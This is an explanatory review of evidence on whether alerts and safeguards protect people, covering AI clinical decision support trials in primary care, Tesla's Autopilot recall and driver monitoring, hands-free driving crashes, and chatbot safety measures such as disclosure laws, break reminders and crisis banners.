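Four days after that study ended, a larger team began a trial with patients' health as its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine*. It was a *cluster-randomised trial*, meaning that the researchers randomly assigned each clinical officer, along with all their patients, to a group with AI Consult or a group without it. If they had assigned patients individually, an officer might have applied what an alert taught them to a patient who was meant to be treated without the tool.

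In the trial, 103 officers at 16 clinics treated 9,691 enrolled patients. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, then decided whether treatment had failed. They counted treatment as failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

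Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so we can't tell from this trial whether the tool prevented treatment failures.

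The raw percentages slightly favour working without the tool, while the adjusted estimate favours the tool. This can happen because the clinics contributed very different numbers of patients to the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic, for instance, had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to do badly whichever officer they saw, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, when the number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

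The same panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits. When officers had the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But Agweyu and colleagues found no such improvement in the treatment of particular conditions. Among patients with a fever, 42% received the right antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it. Officers with the tool diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed, compared with 5.5% for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, and some of these groups were small. Officers with the tool spent slightly less on antibiotics, and the saving per patient was larger than the four cents it cost to run the model.

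The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, neutral in 4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their choice justified in only 28% of cases. Overreliance was the danger in the Ohio State experiment with nursing students, but here the bigger problem was underreliance. Officers can read good advice in a pop-up and still not act on it. The researchers offered no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to know how it worked in routine care.

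The trial found no sign that the tool was dangerous. Seventeen patients without the tool and 14 with it died or went to hospital, and reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. With so few serious events, though, the trial could have missed a rare harm or benefit.

### Why fewer errors might not mean healthier patients

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. Trial co-author Alastair Denniston says in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that many of these patients need little treatment, so better reasoning "may only result in small changes in patient outcomes". An officer who prescribes an antibiotic for a cold has made an error, but the patient will almost certainly recover. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about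 half of all visits, yet only about 4% of the patients whom Penda reached were not feeling better a week later. Most of those errors can't have had much effect on how patients felt in the short term.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to have 80% *statistical power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the tool halved treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Few medical interventions halve bad outcomes across every kind of illness. The researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Five fewer per 1,000 would mean 2,000 fewer failures across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, which is well worth having at four cents a patient. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

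Two weeks may be too short to see some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, he might well have got over his fever within two weeks, and the trial would have counted his treatment as a success. We can't tell from one case how often this happens. But treatment for high blood pressure or diabetes also takes much longer than two weeks to prevent serious illness.

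The officers without the tool may also have performed better than usual, because many had probably used the first version in 2024 and some may have had access to the second during the 2025 study. If they had learnt from it, as the falling number of first-check red alerts suggests, the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit.

A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. The best evidence for this comes from *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), which tested a different AI assistant at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patients. The physicians also rated the original and revised plans, and for 491 patients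 these ratings were properly blinded, with the plans in random order.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported that the assistant helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. However, the physicians who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions reduced this by only about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The revised plans left out necessary medication slightly less often but included more tests that the physicians considered useless. Laboratory results showed that the assistant led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, without finding more cases of any of the three.

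Abaluck and colleagues then gave the notes of 59 patients to academic physicians who had never met the patients. The academics found errors in fewer of the revised plans than of the originals, a difference of 16 percentage points. The physicians at the clinics had found a drop of only four points for the same patients, which could easily be due to chance. Someone who has only the notes can't know what the health worker failed to notice or write down, so a plan that fits the notes may not suit the patient.

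The academics may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics, who had more training, may have better understood the long-term benefits of treating it. The study also couldn't measure effects on patients' health, because the physicians treated everyone without using the AI's advice. But it gives good reason not to treat ratings of notes as a substitute for patient outcomes, and the error reductions in both Penda studies come from such ratings.

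Penda's studies and the trial used GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. A newer model would probably notice more problems and give better advice, but that would do little for patients whose officers don't act on it. Officers in the trial fully followed only a fifth of red alerts, although nearly all the advice was already sound.

### Changing the alert but not the AI

Both studies of AI Consult compared officers who had the tool with officers who had no AI, so they don't show whether an interface that follows the guidelines works better than one that doesn't. The benefits might have come entirely from the model's medical knowledge, and a cruder display of the same advice might have worked just as well. Penda's switch from a button to automatic checks is closer to a test of design, but Penda never ran the two versions side by side.

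A trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee isolated the design of an alert. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, used a statistical model to estimate each neurology patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. When the risk was at least 2%, the software randomly chose one of two ways to inform the clinician. It either interrupted the clinician with a pop-up and also placed a notice in the patient's summary panel, or it showed only the notice, which the clinician could hover over to see the same information.

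Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%), compared with 12 of 307 with only the notice (4%). The same model produced both alerts, so this large difference must be due to the design. Some of these decisions may not have led to an assessment, since the patients' notes recorded one in only 22% of visits with the pop-up. Notes recorded an assessment in 4% of visits with only the notice, compared with 8% at the same clinics a year earlier, before either alert existed.

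In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, a usability study, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison by randomly assigning hospital clinicians to receive the same advice about a heart-failure drug as a pop-up or in a sidebar. Walsh and colleagues cite this among several studies in which interruptive alerts changed behaviour more than passive ones. They also cite research in which clinicians preferred passive alerts but admitted they might not notice them. As in the meal experiment, people may not prefer the design that works best.

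The Vanderbilt model triggered an alert in only 8% of visits, so habituation was probably less of a problem there than at Penda. Even so, clinicians declined to assess the patient in more than half of visits with a pop-up.

The Vanderbilt trial was far too small to show whether the pop-up prevented any suicide attempts, and the researchers found no record of suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group over the following 30 days. The model's average estimate of about 3% implied nearly 20 attempts, so either the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics or the medical records missed some attempts. If the model overestimated the risk, the pop-up mostly led clinicians to assess people who were in little danger.

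## Did stricter driver monitoring reduce crashes?

In the clinical trials, the design of an alert changed what clinicians did, but serious harm was too rare to show whether patients benefited. Researchers have a better chance of detecting an effect on harm with *partial driving automation*, in which a car steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching the road. Millions of cars run similar software, a carmaker can change its warnings with an update, and police record the crashes. The typical danger is unintended misuse, in which the car drives well for so long that the driver stops paying attention and isn't ready when it reaches something it can't handle.

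Carmakers try to prevent this with *driver monitoring*. Some systems infer attention from the small forces a driver applies to the steering wheel, and others track the driver's head and eyes with a camera. If the driver seems inattentive, the car displays a message, then adds a chime, and may finally slow down or temporarily lock the driver out of the automation.

### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating it in August 2021. Claims Journal's *US Agency Seeks Updated Responses from Tesla in Autopilot Probe* (2023) reports that nine of 11 crashed cars showed no driver engagement and gave no visual or audible alert until the last minute before the collision. Four gave no alert at all during the final period of Autopilot use.

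The investigation found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). NHTSA blamed Autopilot's design because the system steered well enough to make drivers confident but did too little to keep them attentive.

On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars. It described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", formally treating poor interface design as a safety defect. The remedy was a software update with five changes, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists.

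| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't realise that automatic steering has switched off | An optional setting in which turning the wheel by accident switches off both the steering and the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls on other roads |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they turn Autopilot on | Closer monitoring in the moments after it starts |
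| Drivers repeatedly ignore warnings | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Warnings are easy to overlook | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

Before the first change, nudging the wheel could, by default, cancel the automatic steering but leave the cruise control on. The car then kept its speed with nobody steering. If both switch off together, the driver can tell from the loss of speed that something has changed.

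Updates reach cars much faster than guidelines reach products. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 cars as remedied in its first entry, for the first quarter of 2024, and 2,007,492 out of 2,031,220, or almost 99%, in its January 2026 entry. But a car counts as remedied once it has the software, even if its owner never turns on the optional setting.

### Why the regulator reopened the question

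On 25 April 2024, just over four months after the recall, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a remedy works. It knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the update. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In six, it spun or slid on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering and left the cruise control on.

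The optional setting was meant for that last situation, but in cars already on the road it was off by default. Owners had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. NHTSA didn't report how many of the five drivers had turned it on. None of the five changes was specifically about slippery roads. Tesla had released a separate update to reduce skidding on wet roads, and NHTSA wanted to know why it wasn't part of the recall.

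NHTSA's engineers also tested cars before and after the update with the cabin camera covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began. This suggests that the update changed little for drivers whose camera was blocked, and blocking it is an easy way to defeat the monitoring. The test doesn't show what happens when the camera has a clear view.

These were good reasons to doubt the remedy, but the 20 crashes don't show that it failed. Judging that requires the *exposure*, the amount of use by which to divide a count of incidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that cars had four such crashes per 100 million Autopilot miles before the update.

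| Autopilot miles driven by updated cars | Crashes | Crashes per 100 million miles | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 20 | 8 | Doubled |
| 500 million | 20 | 4 | None |
| 1 billion | 20 | 2 | Halved |

A drop in crashes could also be due to chance. Even if nothing about the cars or drivers changed, a period that had 20 crashes could easily have had 14 or 27.

NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on and the update installed, with Autopilot on but no update, and with Autopilot off. It also asked for monthly mileage back to January 2021, the number of warnings and suspensions, and the time between the last warning and each crash. For each of the five changes, it asked how Tesla had tested the design on people and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the change would prevent.

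Even with complete answers, the effect of stricter monitoring would be hard to isolate. About 90% of the cars had the update within a few months, so those without it soon became a small and probably unusual comparison group. Tesla also released other safety updates around the same time, and the better handling of wet roads might explain part of any drop in crashes.

Suspending drivers from Autopilot could also distort the crash figures. NHTSA asked about crashes in which Autopilot had been on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Those figures would leave out a driver who lost access for a week and crashed while steering by hand, or one who gave up on Autopilot because the new warnings were annoying. The Autopilot crash rate could therefore improve because the least attentive drivers had stopped using it, even though they were still on the road. To find out whether the update made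 anyone safer, researchers would have to count all the crashes of these cars, with Autopilot on or off.

Tesla's answers were due on 1 July 2024. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to the query or a comparison of crash rates before and after the update. The update is the largest redesign of driver monitoring so far and has reached nearly every car it was meant for, but the public still can't tell whether it prevented any crashes.

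### What insurers found when they compared cars

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, have studied more broadly whether cars with partial automation crash less than similar cars without it. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022 with estimates of the miles the cars had driven. She knew which features each car had, but not whether the driver was using them.

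The results for the Nissan Rogue, a family SUV, at first looked good. On highways, Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than Rogues with neither. The reduction was 54% for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62% for those with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, which adds automatic steering.

Cicchino tested whether the automation explained the last improvement by looking at roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use such systems. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT Assist keeps the car in its lane only when the car is following another vehicle. If the automation were preventing the crashes, the advantage should largely disappear on these roads. The table compares Rogues with ProPILOT Assist to Rogues with only the relevant crash-avoidance features.

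| Type of crash | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 26% lower (95% CI 0% to 45%) | 43% lower (20% to 59%) |
| Leaving the lane | 25% lower (0% to 44%) | 31% lower (7% to 49%) |

The advantage was at least as large on the slow roads, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of it. Better headlights are one possible explanation. IIHS (2024) reports that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better-rated headlights, which other research by the institute linked to about 15% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night. The difference in lane departures was also larger in the dark, which is consistent with this explanation. Headlights are a less convincing explanation for crashes into the vehicle ahead, because that vehicle has its own lights. People who paid extra for the system may also have been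 more careful drivers.

The slow-road test has a weakness that Cicchino partly acknowledges, which is that her mileage figures covered all driving and could not be divided by type of road. If people who bought ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on highways, they would have had fewer chances to crash on slow roads, which would make the system look too good there, and more chances on highways, which would hide some of its benefit. The study therefore gives no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

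Cars with BMW's system had an estimated 11% fewer lane departures than cars with only lane departure prevention, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 32% fewer to 17% more. Earlier research on insurance claims for the same Nissan and BMW models had also found no additional benefit from partial automation. David Harkey, the institute's president, called partial automation "a convenience feature".

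BMW is also an example of how easily bundled features mislead. Cars with emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, while those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. But the cars with adaptive cruise control also had a better version of emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar, so Cicchino dropped BMW from her analysis of front-to-rear crashes.

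All these systems date from 2019 or earlier and required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so newer ones may do better or worse. She also cites a separate study that found no meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving. But comparing cars with and without automation doesn't show whether automation is safer with strict monitoring than with lax monitoring.

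### Why the evidence for emergency braking is better

The same kinds of crash records can reveal a large effect when there is one. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (PARTS, 2025) links equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. PARTS is a partnership between NHTSA and carmakers, nine of which supplied data for the study.

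Cars with automatic emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 49% less often. For crashes with at least a moderate injury, the reduction was 55%. The overall reduction rose from 44% with older versions to 53% with newer ones. Cicchino found almost the same effect for the Rogue by a different method, which makes both results more believable.

Emergency braking acts only when a crash is close, and it works even if the driver never looks up. Driver monitoring, by contrast, prevents a crash only if the driver notices the alert, looks at the road, recognises the danger and reacts in time. Emergency braking also gives drivers little chance to become complacent, because most rarely experience it.

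PARTS's results for crashes in which a car left the road show a similar contrast on a smaller scale. Cars that only warned drivers about drifting out of their lane had no significant reduction in these crashes, while cars that also steered back had 5.3% fewer. The reduction was about the same (4.4%) for cars that added continuous lane centring, the steering half of partial automation. As in Cicchino's study, the researchers knew what equipment each car had but not whether it was on. Some drivers turn lane warnings off because they find them irritating, which would make the warnings look less effective than they are for people who keep them on. But a feature that people turn off is less useful for a regulator deciding what to require.

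Emergency braking works better against some hazards than others. The version that detects pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only about 8.5%. Emergency braking also performs poorly when a car approaches a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark, a hazard that an inattentive driver relying on partial automation may fail to see.

### Rating the safeguards

IIHS began rating the safeguards on partial driving automation in March 2024. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), it rated none of the 14 systems good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The Tesla software it tested predated the recall.

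The ratings turn general advice into requirements that an engineer can check. A car should detect when the driver looks down, when something covers the camera, and when the driver's hands are off the wheel. In hands-free systems, it should also detect when the driver is holding a foam block the size of a phone. Within 10 seconds, the car should alert the driver in two ways, such as a sound and a message. Before 20 seconds, it should add a third kind of alert or begin to slow down. If the driver still doesn't respond, it must start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help, and keep the automation off for the rest of the trip.

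The best system, Lexus Teammate, gave its first alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven others gave no two-part alert within the first 15 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels more than a quarter of a mile. Some systems also worked with seat belts unfastened or emergency braking switched off, so a driver could use an unproven system without a proven safety feature.

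These requirements leave little room for a product to follow only the letter of the advice, compared with the Microsoft rule about making clear how well a system works. But they still specify only how the car should behave. IIHS based them on research on attention and distraction, and has not shown that cars with higher ratings have fewer crashes.

### How drivers adapt to alerts

An alert can work as intended and still produce habits its designers didn't want. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, a study led by Alexandra Mueller of IIHS, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. About half of these warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

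Over the month, the drivers responded to warnings more quickly and fewer warnings escalated, but they also spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more. They had learnt how long they could ignore the road before a warning came, and how to stop it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes some of them as continuing with distracting activities between quick moves to stop the alerts. A carmaker that tracked only response times and escalations would wrongly conclude that its safeguards were teaching people to pay attention.

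Fourteen people are too few to show how common this is. The study also had no group that drove without alerts, so some of the extra distraction might have come from drivers growing comfortable with Autopilot rather than from its warnings. A parallel study of Volvo's system also found that some drivers multitasked more as they got used to it. Mueller's view that escalating alerts are very effective at changing behaviour, but not always in the way one would want, seems fair.

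These findings are also relevant to Tesla's recall, because most of its changes were meant to make warnings stricter or harder to miss, or to penalise people who ignored them. A driver who has learnt to answer every warning promptly may never receive a suspension, even if they rarely watch the road between warnings, so suspensions could fall to zero without any improvement in safety.

Another approach is to encourage drivers to stay involved, so that they need fewer reminders to pay attention. Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. In a survey that IIHS describes in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The difference is large, but the survey measured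 what people say they would do, and people who like to steer may choose cars that let them.

### Two fatal crashes in hands-free mode

Two crashes in early 2024 show how a driver can satisfy a fairly advanced monitoring system without watching the road. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways and tracks their gaze with a camera. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, reported its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

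In San Antonio, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been looking at the navigation screen. BlueCruise gave an alert when a driver looked away from the road for five seconds straight, and it had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. During the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance restarted the five-second timer but was too short for him to recognise the danger. He looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds.

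Eight days later in Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit two stopped vehicles and killed both drivers. Its driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using a phone, but the monitoring system recorded her as looking ahead. When NTSB investigators seated another person in the same position with a phone at the top of the steering wheel, the camera consistently registered looking at the phone as looking at the road.

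In ratings published nine days after the Philadelphia crash, IIHS reported a related weakness: Ford's systems did not detect when the driver's hands were holding something. They came close to meeting all of the IIHS monitoring requirements and met every requirement for the timing of attention reminders. The Mach-E's monitoring and reminders were better than most, but they did not prevent either crash.

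Stricter rules existed in Europe. To earn a top rating from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, a car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds, and must also add up shorter glances. Looking away for a total of ten seconds within any 30 counts as distraction, and the count resets only after the driver watches the road for two full seconds. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit. It is less clear whether another alert would have saved anyone, since he had already received two and gone back to the screen.

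Both cars had Ford's adaptive cruise control, which above 65 mph deliberately doesn't slow down for vehicles it has never detected moving, because it might mistake a bridge or a sign for a car and brake suddenly in traffic. Few drivers would guess this, and the owner's manual didn't mention it. The omission clearly breaches the common advice to tell users what a system can and can't do, but better documentation might not have changed the outcome. NTSB concluded that neither driver's knowledge of the system was a factor. It doubts that instructions and warnings keep drivers attentive, and prefers designs that keep them involved.

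The NTSB recommended that BlueCruise add up short distractions, distinguish between a driver looking at a phone and one looking at the road, and keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It also asked the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for partial automation, because the country had none. According to the trade publication CBT News, the board concluded that both crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise. NHTSA had three open investigations of BlueCruise at the time of the hearing.

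Investigations like these are the best way to find out how a safeguard failed in a particular case, if the car recorded enough data. Without that data, even the automation's role can be unclear. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that after a Tesla killed a woman in her home in 2026, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed. But crash investigations can't show how often monitoring succeeds, because when an alert makes a driver look up in time, there is no crash to investigate.

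### Has anyone linked better safeguards to fewer crashes?

No published study appears to test how stricter monitoring alone affects crashes. Tesla's update comes closest, because the same cars had both the old and new versions, but its results depend on mileage data that isn't public.

Comparing the crash rates of highly and poorly rated systems wouldn't show whether stricter monitoring reduced crashes. A Lexus LS and a Tesla Model 3 differ in price, in the age and habits of their owners, and in how well they brake and steer by themselves. How much people use the automation differs even more. Cicchino cites a study in which 28% of cars with Super Cruise were never driven with it on, while drivers who did use it had it on for an average of 40% of their miles on suitable roads. A valid comparison would also need far more crashes than are likely to occur with any one system in a short time.

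The evidence for stricter monitoring is therefore indirect. Looking away from the road is dangerous, drivers do it more when the car is steering, and alerts make them look back. This is a reasonable basis for requiring better safeguards, particularly where the fix is a cheap software change, but it doesn't show how many crashes they would prevent. Some drivers learnt to time their distractions, which is a reason to expect a smaller reduction in crashes than a short test would suggest.

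Monitoring that operates only during automated driving may also have few crashes to prevent. In 2021, the types of crash that partial automation might prevent on US interstates made up only 6% of all police-reported crashes, and drivers use the automation for only part of their time on those roads. Since July 2026, the European Union has required every new car to warn distracted drivers, whether or not the automation is on. This rule covers much more driving, so any effect on crashes should be easier to detect.

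## Do warnings and reminders protect people who use chatbots?

A chatbot company has to infer from a person's messages that they are in trouble, whereas a car's camera can detect a driver looking away from the road. The harms include suicide, self-harm, delusions that grow over weeks of conversation, and dependence on a chatbot that displaces relationships with other people. Companies and lawmakers have responded with reminders that the chatbot isn't human, prompts to take a break, banners with a crisis line's number, and alerts to parents. Unlike the accuracy disclaimers discussed earlier, these measures are meant to protect the user even when everything the chatbot says is factually correct.

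### What New York and California require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), operators must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Operators must also have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day, and Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) explains that only the state's attorney general can seek it.

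California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not those that only do customer service or technical work. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If they know that a user is a minor, they must always disclose this and, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Operators must also publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content that includes crisis referrals. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

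According to a California Legislature bill analysis, late amendments to the bill dropped the three-hour reminders for users not known to be minors and replaced outside audits with self-reporting. The bill lost some supporters as a result.

California won't require operators to report data until 1 July 2027. Each company will then report how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous year and describe its protocols. A rising count could mean better detection, more users, more distress or more needless referrals. It won't show how many people in danger saw no referral or what happened to those who saw one. Comparing states before and after their laws took effect may reveal more.

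### Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human

Lawmakers hope that people who remember they are talking to software will be less likely to become attached to it. Reminders could work if people tend to forget this or never knew it.

Most people seem to know they are talking to an AI. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults chat briefly with a bot that argued for a political policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). A randomly chosen third saw no label. Another third saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. The rest saw the label and the bot's instructions, which showed what position it would argue for and that it had been told to hide its aim of persuading them.

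The bot shifted opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. When people had seen the instructions, the shift was only 6.3 points. The label alone also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the bot, the experiment's closest measure of attachment. Almost 98% of the people who saw only the label remembered it afterwards, so few had overlooked it. But 98–99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

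One short political conversation is very different from months of talking with a companion chatbot, and an average across 1,500 adults is weak evidence about the few who might really be confused. The experiment does suggest that a disclosure is more useful when it contains something people don't already know. A companion app might disclose how the company makes money from long conversations, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test such a notice.

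Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, think that reminding people a chatbot isn't human could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the opinion paper they published in February 2026. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they already know their companion isn't human. Some confide in it because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. Others are sad that their companion isn't a person, so a reminder could make an isolated user feel more alone. In the most extreme case, they warn, a reminder could contribute to a wish to die in order to join the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message.

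This argument is plausible, but it draws on research about attachment to chatbots, not on a trial of the reminders. The step about confiding is also open to dispute. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a small experiment in which people revealed more to a chatbot introduced as human, even though they knew it wasn't. Neuroscience News covers work on chatbot addiction by other researchers, who think reminders within the chat could help.

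A reminder can affect people even when it tells them nothing new, because it can bring a familiar fact to mind at a particular moment. That could make a lonely person feel worse, or prompt them to call a friend. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to follow isolated users who do and don't receive reminders. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that companies may need to pause reminders at some moments, but New York's rule requires notifications on a fixed schedule, with no exception for users in distress.

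### Prompts to take a break

Breaks might reduce people's dependence on a chatbot by limiting the time they spend with it. They might also make conversations safer by keeping them short, because a model's safeguards can weaken in long ones. *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates technology for families, found that chatbots often responded well to brief messages about mental health but did much worse in longer conversations.

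The evidence on dependence is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. But the researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, in which case taking a break wouldn't make them less lonely.

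ChatGPT began showing break reminders in long sessions on 4 August 2025. 9to5Mac (2025) reports that OpenAI measures success by return visits, not by how long people stay. By that measure, a user who takes a break and returns the next day counts as a success, even if they have become dependent on the chatbot.

The nearest evidence on whether such prompts reduce use comes from social media. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* describes a lawsuit in which Kentucky officials allege that TikTok's time-limit prompts reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to reconsider the design if it reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%. If so, TikTok didn't want the prompts to reduce use by much, and more insistent prompts might have a larger effect.

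A reminder can help only if users see it. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers posing as teenagers sent nearly 2,000 prompts after OpenAI launched its teen version on 18 August 2026. They saw two break reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one chat, so a teenager who keeps opening new chats could spend all evening in the app without seeing any.

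### Crisis banners

A crisis banner gives a user in danger a quick way to reach a trained person, if the software recognises the danger. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026) tested this with ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to answer the public's medical questions. They wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and submitted each in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and sex. A banner linking to the 988 crisis line appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

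The banner was also less reliable for patients who seemed to be in more danger. It appeared for only one of six descriptions in which the patient had thought of a specific method, but more consistently for a patient who hadn't thought of one.

The software was erratic in the case of a 27-year-old who reported weeks of suicidal thoughts and had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on whether he was in danger. In both versions, the written reply advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians in the study considered acceptable. The missing banner was a failure of the interface, and counting banners can't show whether the written replies were good.

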